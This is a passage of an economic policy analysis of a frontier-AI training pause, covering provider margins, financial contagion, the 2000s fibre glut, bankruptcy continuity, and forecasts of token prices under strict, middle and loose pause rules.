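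A pause would give these rivals time to catch up. The best model now sells at a large premium. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. If rivals could match Fable and nobody could surpass it, most of that premium would disappear. Providers would also no longer need high prices to fund the next model.

The opposing argument is that a provider gains nothing by undercutting its rivals if it has no chips to serve the customers it wins. The economist Francis Edgeworth worked out this logic in the 1890s. Suppose customers want 100 units of service and will pay up to $10 for each, while a unit costs $1 to provide. Two firms sell identical service, and each can supply 60 units. A firm that charges $10 while its rival undercuts it still sells the 40 units that the rival can't supply, for a profit of $360. Undercutting the rival would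 sell 60 units, but that earns more than $360 only if the price is above $7. Neither firm therefore has a reason to go below $7, even though together they can supply 20% more than customers want.

In general, if each firm can always fall back on customers its rivals have no room for:

lowest price = cost + (highest price − cost) × units rivals can't supply ÷ the firm's own capacity

The same total capacity gives very different prices when more firms share it:

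| Firms | Capacity of each | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | $7.00 |
| 5 | 24 | $2.50 |
| 10 | 12 | $1.00, equal to cost |
| 2, with more chips | 90 | $2.00 |

(Own calculation.)

A regulator who approves only two or three providers could therefore keep prices high without intending to. Approving more providers would lower prices even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Recent evidence mostly favours the second argument. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of serving rose 135% in a year while its revenue rose 14-fold. Its gross margin rose from about 12% in the first half of 2025 (own calculation from these figures) to 85% a year later, while OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies also sold strong models. Better chips and software must have helped, and so did demand that exceeded supply. But Anthropic led in coding for much of that time, so the figures don't show how much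 of the gain came from scarcity and how much from having the best model.

The third quarter is a better test, because Anthropic temporarily lost ground to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes slower growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practical quality, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. That is only 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been (own calculation, assuming the cuts won no extra sales). The adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to short-term computing. Strong rivals therefore slowed Anthropic's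 growth, but the chip shortage reduced its margin more than they did.

Cheap open models have not taken most of the revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This comparison understates the competitive pressure from Chinese models, because American hosts such as Fireworks keep the revenue when they serve those models.

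Whether providers can live on serving revenue could depend largely on the rules of the pause. If the limit is the capability of the best existing model, competitors could keep training until they match it, perhaps within months. If it is the 10²⁴ training operations that Scher and colleagues propose, competitors could not legally repeat the leaders' training runs. Today's ranking would then partly persist, and the owners of the best closed models would keep an advantage that competitors could not eliminate through training.

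Providers' margins would most likely fall and then recover. In the first months, chips freed from training would create some surplus capacity, and companies hosting the same open models would be the first to cut prices. If factories supplied no new chips, growing demand would use up the surplus in about a year, and margins would rise again. If chip sales continued and regulators approved many hosts, margins could stay low for well over a year. Providers would then need their cash reserves, and smaller providers have far less in reserve than Anthropic.

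### Who would bear the loss

A provider can earn a large profit from serving and still be worth far less than investors paid. Before Anthropic listed its shares, Tully reported an expected value of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. A company with $80 billion of revenue, no growth and the 55% margin from the best case would earn $44 billion a year before tax. At 15 times earnings, it would be worth $660 billion, about a third of the expected value. At the 17% margin, it would be worth about $210 billion (own calculation; the multiple is an assumption). Even if every chatbot kept working, shareholders would take this loss as soon as the market believed the pause was real.

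Lenders are the next group at risk, because the owners of rented chips often borrow against the rental contract. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's construction plans. A chip maker that has guaranteed the chips' value at the end of a lease also loses money if second-hand prices fall.

Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Suppose lenders provided 70% of that and the tenant stops paying after a year. If equipment made up 80% of the cost and has lost the same share of its value as in the earlier resale case, where a chip's price fell from $69,400 to $30,000, the site is worth $17.3 billion less. The owners lose their entire $11.4 billion, and the lenders lose the other $5.9 billion, or 22% of their loan (own calculation, assuming that the building keeps its value and the owners have repaid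 nothing). Lenders who finance only the chips would lose a larger share.

Cloud companies are exposed in several ways. Using the October filing, Kahn counts at least $389.9 billion that Anthropic has pledged to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Rijo reports that the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion a week later. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so if Anthropic failed, Google would lose both a customer and an investment, and would have to find other customers for the computing capacity. Chip makers would lose future orders for every data centre that companies then cancelled, and chips make up most of a data centre's cost.

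In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and that the tangled way companies finance AI made trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also considered share prices stretched on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A pause would disappoint those expectations for every company on the same day. Governments planning a pause should probably tell their central banks early, and banks could then test their loans against a halt in growth before the announcement.

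### The fibre-optic glut after 2000

Investors have overbuilt a network before, in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many of the companies believed it was doubling every three or four months. Engineers also learned to send many more signals down each fibre, so capacity grew even after companies stopped laying cable. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fibre was in use when the market collapsed.

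Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion of assets and $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $407 million, or 2% of those assets (own calculation). WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, went bankrupt that July with about $107 billion of assets, then the largest American bankruptcy. Suppliers suffered as badly, and shares in Corning, which makes optical fibre, fell from more than $100 to little over $1.

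Most customers barely noticed the bankruptcies. WorldCom kept its network running under court protection and emerged in 2004 with a fraction of its debt. New owners who had bought fibre cheaply could charge low prices and still make a profit. KPNQwest, in Europe, was an exception. It went bankrupt in May 2002 and still had profitable customers and working cables, but part of its network shut down in July because the administrators had run out of money to pay staff and power bills.

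An AI pause would differ from this in ways that point in both directions:

- **Size of the surplus.** More than nine-tenths of the fibre was idle. AI chips are busy today, and the earlier middle case has a pause raising the world's serving capacity by only 14%.
- **Working life.** Fibre lasts for decades, so its buyers could wait for demand to arrive. A chip may have five years.
- **Running costs.** Unused fibre costs little to keep. Chips need power and skilled staff, though an owner can switch them off.
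- **Borrowers.** Many of the telecoms companies had no other business. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have large profits from elsewhere, although their own borrowing is growing fast.
- **Reversibility.** Nobody could repeal the fibre glut. A government could end a pause at any time and make training chips valuable again, so creditors might hold out for a better price instead of selling cheaply to someone who would run them.

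The fibre companies failed even though demand was doubling, because supply and debt had grown faster. An AI provider could fail the same way if it had signed contracts for tenfold growth and got only twofold growth.

### Spotting a provider in trouble

A regulator could follow a few figures every quarter. Anthropic's latest numbers give a starting point, and the warning levels are rough judgements.

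| Sign | Anthropic in autumn 2026 | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for each dollar of computing | $1.72, down from $2.08 | Below $1.50 |
| Cash, investments and available credit, divided by payments due within a year | 2.1 | Below 1 |
| Contracted revenue divided by the same payments | 0.2 | Falling for two quarters |
| Revenue from the five largest customers | About 25% | The loss of any one |

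(Own calculation for the second and third rows. The first warning level follows from Anthropic's other costs, which take about a third of revenue without the donations, so computing can take at most two-thirds.)

Some signs that a provider is short of money appear before its accounts are published. It may offer steep discounts to customers who pay years in advance, or sublet chips it has reserved. Kahn reports that Anthropic already offers discounts for long contracts with minimum spending, which is sensible for a growing company, so the size of a discount is a better sign of trouble than its existence. A provider in serious trouble might also quietly serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Replay checks would catch this, and inspectors could tell whoever supervises the company's finances.

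### Keeping the service running

The obvious tool in the United States is Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court reduces its debts. The company can also reject contracts it could not otherwise cancel. Those suppliers then join the other creditors and usually recover part of what they are owed. A provider like Anthropic could probably survive this as a business. Serving cost it about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, so its revenue could fall by 80% and still cover that cost.

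It would still need cash for the first weeks, as KPNQwest did. Regulators could require every large provider to set aside three months of serving costs in an account that other creditors can't touch. For Anthropic that would be about $2.5 billion, less than 2% of the cash and investments it held in September (own calculation).

Another company could also take over the customers. When an energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator appoints a supplier of last resort to serve its customers. A company replacing an AI provider of Anthropic's size would also need the provider's chips, since nobody would have enough spare capacity. It would need the model too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell Claude through their cloud platforms, so they would have less to learn than a newcomer. For other closed models, a provider could leave an encrypted copy of the weights and serving software with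 an approved host, which could open it only on a court's order. One or two hosts would be enough, and each extra copy would give thieves another target. Customers of open-weight models can switch most easily, because they can move to any host with spare capacity.

The weights may be the hardest asset to deal with. During a pause they might fetch more than the chips, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, which could be a foreign government or a company hoping to resume training the day the pause ends. The pause rules should therefore require the regulator's approval for any sale of a frontier model's weights, including one ordered by a bankruptcy court, and should specify who pays the creditors if the regulator refuses the best offer.

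## Forecasting what consumers would pay

The price of AI during a pause could mean the price of a million tokens from a particular model, the lowest price for a given standard of work from any model, or a user's monthly bill. Over the past few years, the token price of a particular model has mostly stayed the same, the price of a given standard of work has fallen very fast, and monthly bills have often risen, so a forecast has to specify which price it covers.

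### How the three prices moved up to late 2026

Companies used to leave a model's price alone after release. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) examined price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a company changing a closed model's token price. Customers who stay with an old model can therefore pay more than they would for a better new one. In April 2026, American businesses paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, according to Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses*. Ramp handles corporate spending, so it can see what its customers actually pay.

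This habit weakened in the summer of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after its launch, and that Anthropic announced cuts too. If OpenAI didn't change Luna's weights, the cut shows that a fixed model's price can fall a long way without any training. OpenAI probably achieved part of the cut by accepting a thinner margin, since Luna became cheaper than some open Chinese models.

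The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much further. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of the science questions in GPQA-diamond correctly. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model answered 53% of them correctly at 12 cents per million tokens, according to Epoch AI. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on that test fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

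Later estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. They priced a whole test instead of a single token, which matters because reasoning models write far more tokens per answer. They also left out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives very roughly the same range but describes the older data as less than ideal evidence. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year (own calculation).

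Prices don't fall this fast for every ability. On GPQA-diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. During a pause, today's best scores would age and no higher ones would replace them, so the very fast price falls at the frontier would probably give way to slower ones, even under generous rules.

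A user's bill depends on how many tokens they use as well as the price per token, and token use has grown. An agent can take 20 to 100 turns to finish one task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or longer reasoning. People who always wanted the best answer have therefore paid more over time.

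List prices for the best models follow no common pattern. Tunguz, in *AI model inflation*, gives $12 per million output tokens for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5, and finds that Google's prices have tripled each year while Anthropic's have held steady or fallen. A model with a lower list price can still cost more to use. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) recommends comparing the cost of a completed task, calculated as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. If a task takes 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, one attempt costs 64 cents with Gemini and $1.50 with Opus at list prices. Gemini is therefore cheaper unless it needs more than 2.3 times as many attempts as Opus (own calculation).

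By the middle of 2026 some businesses had started to economise. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Part of the fall came from price cuts and the rest from companies steering their staff away from the most expensive models, so the average doesn't track the price of any fixed product. March was a peak. Ramp's average for April was 72 cents, and the fall from April to September was only 6% (own calculation, if the two figures are comparable).

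### Checking a 98% fall for tokens and 30% for chips

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that Plan A's chip rules would hardly affect customers, because the price of inference per token falls by 98% a year and the price of computing on AI chips by 30%. His first figure matches Epoch AI's estimate of a 40-fold yearly fall (97.5%). It therefore tracks the price of reaching one level of ability on one test up to early 2025, and doesn't measure the price of a token from a fixed model. The newer range of 5- to 10-fold is a yearly fall of 80% to 90%.

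The second figure is well supported. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar had grown 49% a year since 2023, which makes the same performance 33% cheaper each year (own calculation). Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Alexander's conclusion is reasonable for Plan A, because a rule that adds a few percent to chip prices would make little difference while AI prices are falling 80% a year. But much of that fall comes from training new models, so the same argument doesn't apply to a strict pause.

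### What made the same work cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in prices among chips, algorithms and competition. For chips they use a 30% yearly fall, the same figure as Alexander's. To estimate the effect of competition, they divide the yearly fall for closed models by the fall for open-weight ones, which should sell for little more than the cost of running them because many hosts can offer the same model. After accounting for chips, they attribute the rest of the fall in open-weight models' prices to algorithms. The table gives the yearly fall from each cause for models that offered the best value when they appeared. Multiplying the rows gives the total.

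| Cause | Science questions (GPQA-diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition and thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **Total** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

(The row for competition is an own calculation. It divides the study's estimate for all models, closed and open together, by its estimate for open ones.)

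These estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for the science total runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold. When the same regression includes every open model, not just those offering the best value, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked token prices by market tier rather than by model ability. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year (own calculation). The models in each tier kept improving, so buyers seem to have received much of the progress as better models at a similar price. A pause would stop those improvements, so customers could then benefit only from cheaper service.

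"Algorithms" is too broad a category for planning a pause. It includes both serving software, which leaves the model unchanged, and new models that do the same work with less computing. Epoch AI's examples include compressed caches, which belong to the first group, and distillation and training models to reason more briefly, which belong to the second. There seems to be no study that divides the threefold gain between the two groups. The forecast below assumes a 1.5-fold yearly gain from serving software, as the capacity estimate did, which leaves a twofold gain from smaller models and shorter reasoning.

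Developers can also make serving cheaper by training a smaller model on far more data than usual. Based on figures that Epoch AI cites, a company can use up to about 16 times as much computing on training to get an equally good model that costs a fifth as much to run. A pause prevents this for any model near the training ceiling.

The three cases in the next table are simplified. The treaty text related to MIRI's agreement falls between the strict and middle cases, because it probably allows better batching but restricts new chip designs. Plan A belongs in the loose case.

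| Cause | Strict: no efficiency research, no new chips | Middle: new inference chips, better serving software | Loose: managed growth, distillation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | Stops, and the existing fleet wears out | Continues | Continues |
| Serving software | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Smaller models | Stops | Stops | Continues below the ceiling |
| Shorter reasoning | Only through prompts and settings | Only through prompts, settings and better-organised agents | Continues |
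| Competition | Weak once chips run short | Strong while chips are plentiful | Strong, because rivals can catch up |

### A forecast for one and five years

While chips are scarce, the cost of serving is a poor guide to the price. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving, so its costs could have changed a great deal without forcing it to change its prices. The price then depends on how much money customers want to spend and how much work the chips can do:

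price = starting price × spending ÷ (chips × serving software × output left after checks × smaller models)

The starting price is Ramp's 68 cents, and each term after it is a multiple of its level before the pause. The last term applies only to the price of a given piece of work, because a smaller model doesn't make an unchanged one more efficient. The formula assumes that customers spend the same total whatever the price, so they buy twice as many tokens when the price halves.

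The inputs are mostly assumptions:

- Spending doubles in the first year, in line with the earlier assumption about demand. With frozen models it then slows, reaching six times its starting level after five years. It grows more in the loose case and without a pause, because better models give people more reasons to buy.
- Chips in the strict and middle cases follow the capacity estimate, which starts with 1.65 times the old serving capacity. In the loose case companies keep more chips for training, so capacity starts at 1.3 and then doubles each year.
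- Serving software improves fourfold over five years, less than the 7.6-fold gain that 1.5-fold a year would give, because engineers tend to find the easiest savings first.
- Smaller models and shorter reasoning save a factor of ten over five years instead of 32. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities, and finds heavily distilled models more brittle.

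The table gives each factor after one year and after five.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose | No pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | 2 / 6 | 2 / 6 | 2.5 / 25 | 3 / 60 |
| Chips | 1.5 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 5.1 | 2.6 / 42 | 2.6 / 119 |
| Serving software | 1 / 1 | 1.5 / 4 | 1.5 / 4 | 1.5 / 4 |
| Output left after checks | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.9 | 0.81 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 |
| **A million tokens from the same model** | **$1.12 / $5.04** | **45¢ / 22¢** | **54¢ / 11¢** | **52¢ / 8.6¢** |
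| Smaller models and shorter reasoning | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| **The work a million tokens does today** | **$1.12 / $5.04** | **45¢ / 22¢** | **27¢ / 1.1¢** | **26¢ / 0.9¢** |

(Own calculation.)

The ranges around these prices are very wide. Each range below comes from varying spending and one other factor together. That factor is the output left after checks in the strict case, serving software in the middle case, and smaller models in the loose case.

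| Price of the same work | After one year | After five years | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69¢ to $2.52 | $2.08 to $15 | How fast spending grows |
| Middle | 25¢ to 84¢ | 6¢ to 89¢ | That factories keep selling chips |
| Loose | 11¢ to 66¢ | 0.04¢ to 9¢ | How small a model can do today's work |

(Own calculation. Spending after five years ranges from 3 to 12 times today's level in the first two cases and from 10 to 60 in the third. The output left ranges from 54% to 98%, the five-year gain from software from 2-fold to 7.6-fold, and the gain from smaller models from 3-fold to 100-fold.)

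In the strict case, prices would fall before they rose. The freed chips alone would cut the price from 68 cents to about 41 cents on the first day. Growing demand would bring it back to 68 cents in seven and a half months, or sooner once the checks began to use some of the output. After five years it would be above $5, but nearly all of that rise comes from the assumed growth in spending. If spending stayed at today's level, the price would then be 84 cents (own calculation).

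The middle case's five-year price of 22 cents depends on chip factories supplying new chips. With better software alone, the price would be $1.13 (own calculation). Even 22 cents would be well above the cost of serving. In the worked example, the full cost of serving a large open model was 13.5 cents per million tokens, and a fourfold gain in software efficiency would reduce that to about 3.4 cents. Customers could therefore pay much less than the forecast if regulators approve many competing hosts.

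Lower interest rates during a pause might reduce costs slightly. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026) predicts rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. For the GB300 in the worked example, a rate of 7% instead of 11% reduces the full cost by about 9% (own calculation). Lenders who feared a sudden end to the pause would want a higher rate, which would offset some of that reduction.

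In the loose case, a token from today's models would be no cheaper after one year than without a pause, and it could cost more than in the middle case, because companies would keep more chips for research and better models would attract more spending. The large saving comes from moving work to smaller models. This carries a safety risk, since Forethought points out that companies could keep researching algorithms too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the deal could apply all of them almost at once.

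The formula can be tested against the past year, when OpenAI's revenue tripled and the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold. With the assumed gains from software and smaller models, the formula predicts a 4.6-fold fall in the price of a given piece of work, just short of the observed 5- to 10-fold fall. If the test uses arithmetic capacity instead, which grew 2.6-fold, the predicted fall is only 2.6-fold (own calculation). The forecast uses this slower-growing measure, so it may overstate prices in any case where new chips arrive.

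### Shortages, usage caps and queues

Customers buy more tokens when prices fall, though perhaps not enough to keep total spending constant. In August 2026, the 1% of firms that spend most on AI cut their monthly bill from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, according to Ramp. From the start of August to early September, OpenAI's average price fell 38% and Anthropic's fell 22%. If those firms paid about 30% less per token, they bought about 29% more tokens, so use rose by roughly 0.7% for each 1% cut in price (own calculation). One month of data is very weak evidence, and Ramp warns that many engineers take holidays in August.

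This response, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, has a large effect on the strict case. If demand at the old spending level exceeds supply by a factor of R and the elasticity is e, the price rises by:

R^(1/e)

After five years, R is 7.4 in the strict case. An elasticity of 1 gives the forecast price of $5.04. At 0.7 the price would be about $12, and at 2 it would be $1.85 (own calculation). A high elasticity is plausible if people can switch to small open models on their own computers or do the work themselves.

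Providers might ration use instead of charging several times as much. If they held the price at 68 cents in the strict case, they could meet 61% of demand after one year and 14% after five (own calculation). They could tighten usage caps, answer more slowly at busy times, or send easy questions to a cheaper model. These changes would hide much of the price increase, because a subscription could still cost $20 a month but buy far less.

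Agents complicate any usage cap. An agent that takes 60 turns to do a task and processes 8,000 tokens in each uses as many tokens as 107 chat questions of 4,500 tokens (own calculation). A limit on messages would barely restrain the heaviest users, so a fair cap has to count tokens or computing time. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would rather charge enterprise customers only for completed work than by the token. The provider would then bear the risk of long attempts and failures, and would have a reason to refuse difficult jobs during a shortage.

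Usage caps also give the same allowance to people who need the service badly and people who hardly care about it. A provider could let subscribers buy extra use at the market price, or offer cheap overnight service when business customers leave chips idle. A regulator might want to reserve some capacity for hospitals or emergency services, but that would raise the price for everyone else.

### How tradable permits would enter the price

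Sales of permits under Plan A's cap-and-trade scheme for computing power would fund a dividend for citizens, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

A cap that restricts supply raises prices by itself, because customers compete for the tokens that the permitted chips can produce. The permit mainly determines who gets the extra money. Suppose an hour on a GB300 costs its owner $2.31 and customers will pay $5.00, today's retail rent. A company would then pay up to $2.69 an hour for a permit, or about $23,600 a year. The permit would account for 16 of the 29 cents that customers pay per million tokens, but they would pay the same 29 cents without it if the number of chips stayed the same (own calculation). An auction gives this money to the public, while free permits leave it with whoever already owns the chips. If the cap is too high to restrict anyone, the permit is worth almost nothing.

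Plan A's permits might be cheap for years. *plan a by ai 2040* quotes a cap of fourfold growth a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5-fold. But the quoted passage describes a severe shortage in 2032, when the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and robot permits cost around $200,000 each.

Those figures allow a rough guess at the cost of a chip permit. A dividend of $45,000 for each of about 340 million Americans comes to $15.3 trillion. If the robot cap quadrupled that year, 60 million new permits would raise $12 trillion. New chip permits would have to raise the other $3.3 trillion, or about $900 per H100-equivalent. At the present rate of improvement, an H100-equivalent would cost around $3,700 by 2032, so the permit would add about a quarter to its price (own calculation, assuming that the government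 sells permits only for new capacity and pays everyone the dividend once a year).

Other permit schemes would affect consumers differently. In the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), developers need permits only for high-stakes training runs, and safer developers need fewer of them. Chatbot users would notice little direct effect. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) instead caps only the operations used for inference and lets companies buy, sell or save their quotas, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. That would reward efficient serving, but if chips were already scarce during a pause, a binding cap would worsen the shortage.

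A strict pause creates the same kind of windfall without any permits. After five years, each surviving chip would bring in about six times as much as before because no one could make more. A government could tax that gain and use the revenue to pay for basic access.

### The path without a pause

Without a pause, the forecast is that today's work would cost 0.9 cents after five years. The price in the loose case is nearly the same, so customers there would mainly give up better models. The price in the strict case is several hundred times higher.

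Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much a halt to frontier training would lower economic growth and capability growth over one year, five years and longer. In his scenario, a model as good as Fable or Astra has public weights. Each year, teams can still fine-tune it with perhaps a hundredth of the compute used for its original training, and people can still improve agents, company workflows and data centres.

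This is close to the middle case, but more generous in two ways. Public weights would let any host offer the best model, so competition could push its price towards cost whenever chips were plentiful. The yearly fine-tuning allowance, a hundredth of the training compute, would be 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶, ten times the post-training limit in MIRI's agreement.

Guthmann knew of no good analysis of his question, and the available evidence gives only a partial answer. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At the faster rate, a five-year pause would forgo 70 points. Some of that improvement would have cost users more, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that science scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the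 test constant. The slowdown was only 12% for coding and 14% for competition mathematics. People with a fixed budget would therefore lose less than the headline scores suggest, but programmers would still lose most of the expected gain.

In the forecast, customers' spending after five years is 60 times today's level without a pause and 6 times today's level in the middle case. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $120 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. If their revenue grew in line with the forecast, the difference between the two cases would be about $6.5 trillion a year (own calculation). All of that difference comes from the assumption that better models make people want to spend more. The figure leaves out any benefit beyond what customers pay, and any harm that a pause prevents.

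Some critics expect a much larger loss. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold, and compares pausing it now to pausing electricity in 1880. This is the strongest economic argument against a long, strict pause, but it is weaker against Plan A, under which the economy still grows by up to 100% a year. The reviewer in *plan a by ai 2040* expects slower growth, perhaps 30% to 60% a year under weaker restrictions, which would still be far faster than any rich country has experienced.

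Estimates based on share prices can also mislead. A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* objected that it seems to confuse the stock market with the economy, because investment that leaves AI moves to the next-best use instead of disappearing. A planner could get a better estimate by running *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of growth under AI automation, with and without a limit on training, and adding the price forecasts given here.

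### Who gains and who loses

The effects on three typical users after five years depend heavily on the rules. The table assumes each price changes in line with the price of the same work.

| | Now | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales value of the tokens a free user takes each month (300 questions) | $4.35 | $32 | $1.42 | 7¢ |
| Questions that $20 a month would buy | 1,380 | 190 | 4,200 | 83,000 |
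| An agent task that costs $1.50 today | $1.50 | $11.10 | 49¢ | 2.5¢ |

(Own calculation. It uses the earlier example of a question that costs 1.45 cents.)

Free users would benefit at first, while providers had spare chips and wanted to attract customers. Under strict rules, they would also be the first to lose access, because a provider that could sell the same tokens to a business for $32 would need a lot of advertising revenue to justify giving them away. The provider might still offer free service during quiet hours, when running otherwise idle chips would cost little more than their power and upkeep.

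The heaviest users among subscribers could lose the most from a strict pause. Someone who asks 100 questions a month would stay within the reduced allowance and might notice only slower answers. Under the middle and loose rules, subscribers would gain access to today's most expensive models at ordinary prices. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the best models keep getting more expensive to run, access could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. A pause at the frontier would stop that trend, but it would also mean never getting the next model.

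What businesses would pay depends on how much an answer is worth to them. A law firm could pay several times today's price to have an agent check a contract, while a company that uses AI to sort low-value customer enquiries might go back to hiring people. Firms that build products on a model would save the cost of retesting them after every model release. A long contract at a fixed token price would protect a business from price rises under strict rules but leave it badly overpaying under loose ones, so a buyer who doesn't yet know the rules should ask for a price that can fall with the market and has a ceiling.
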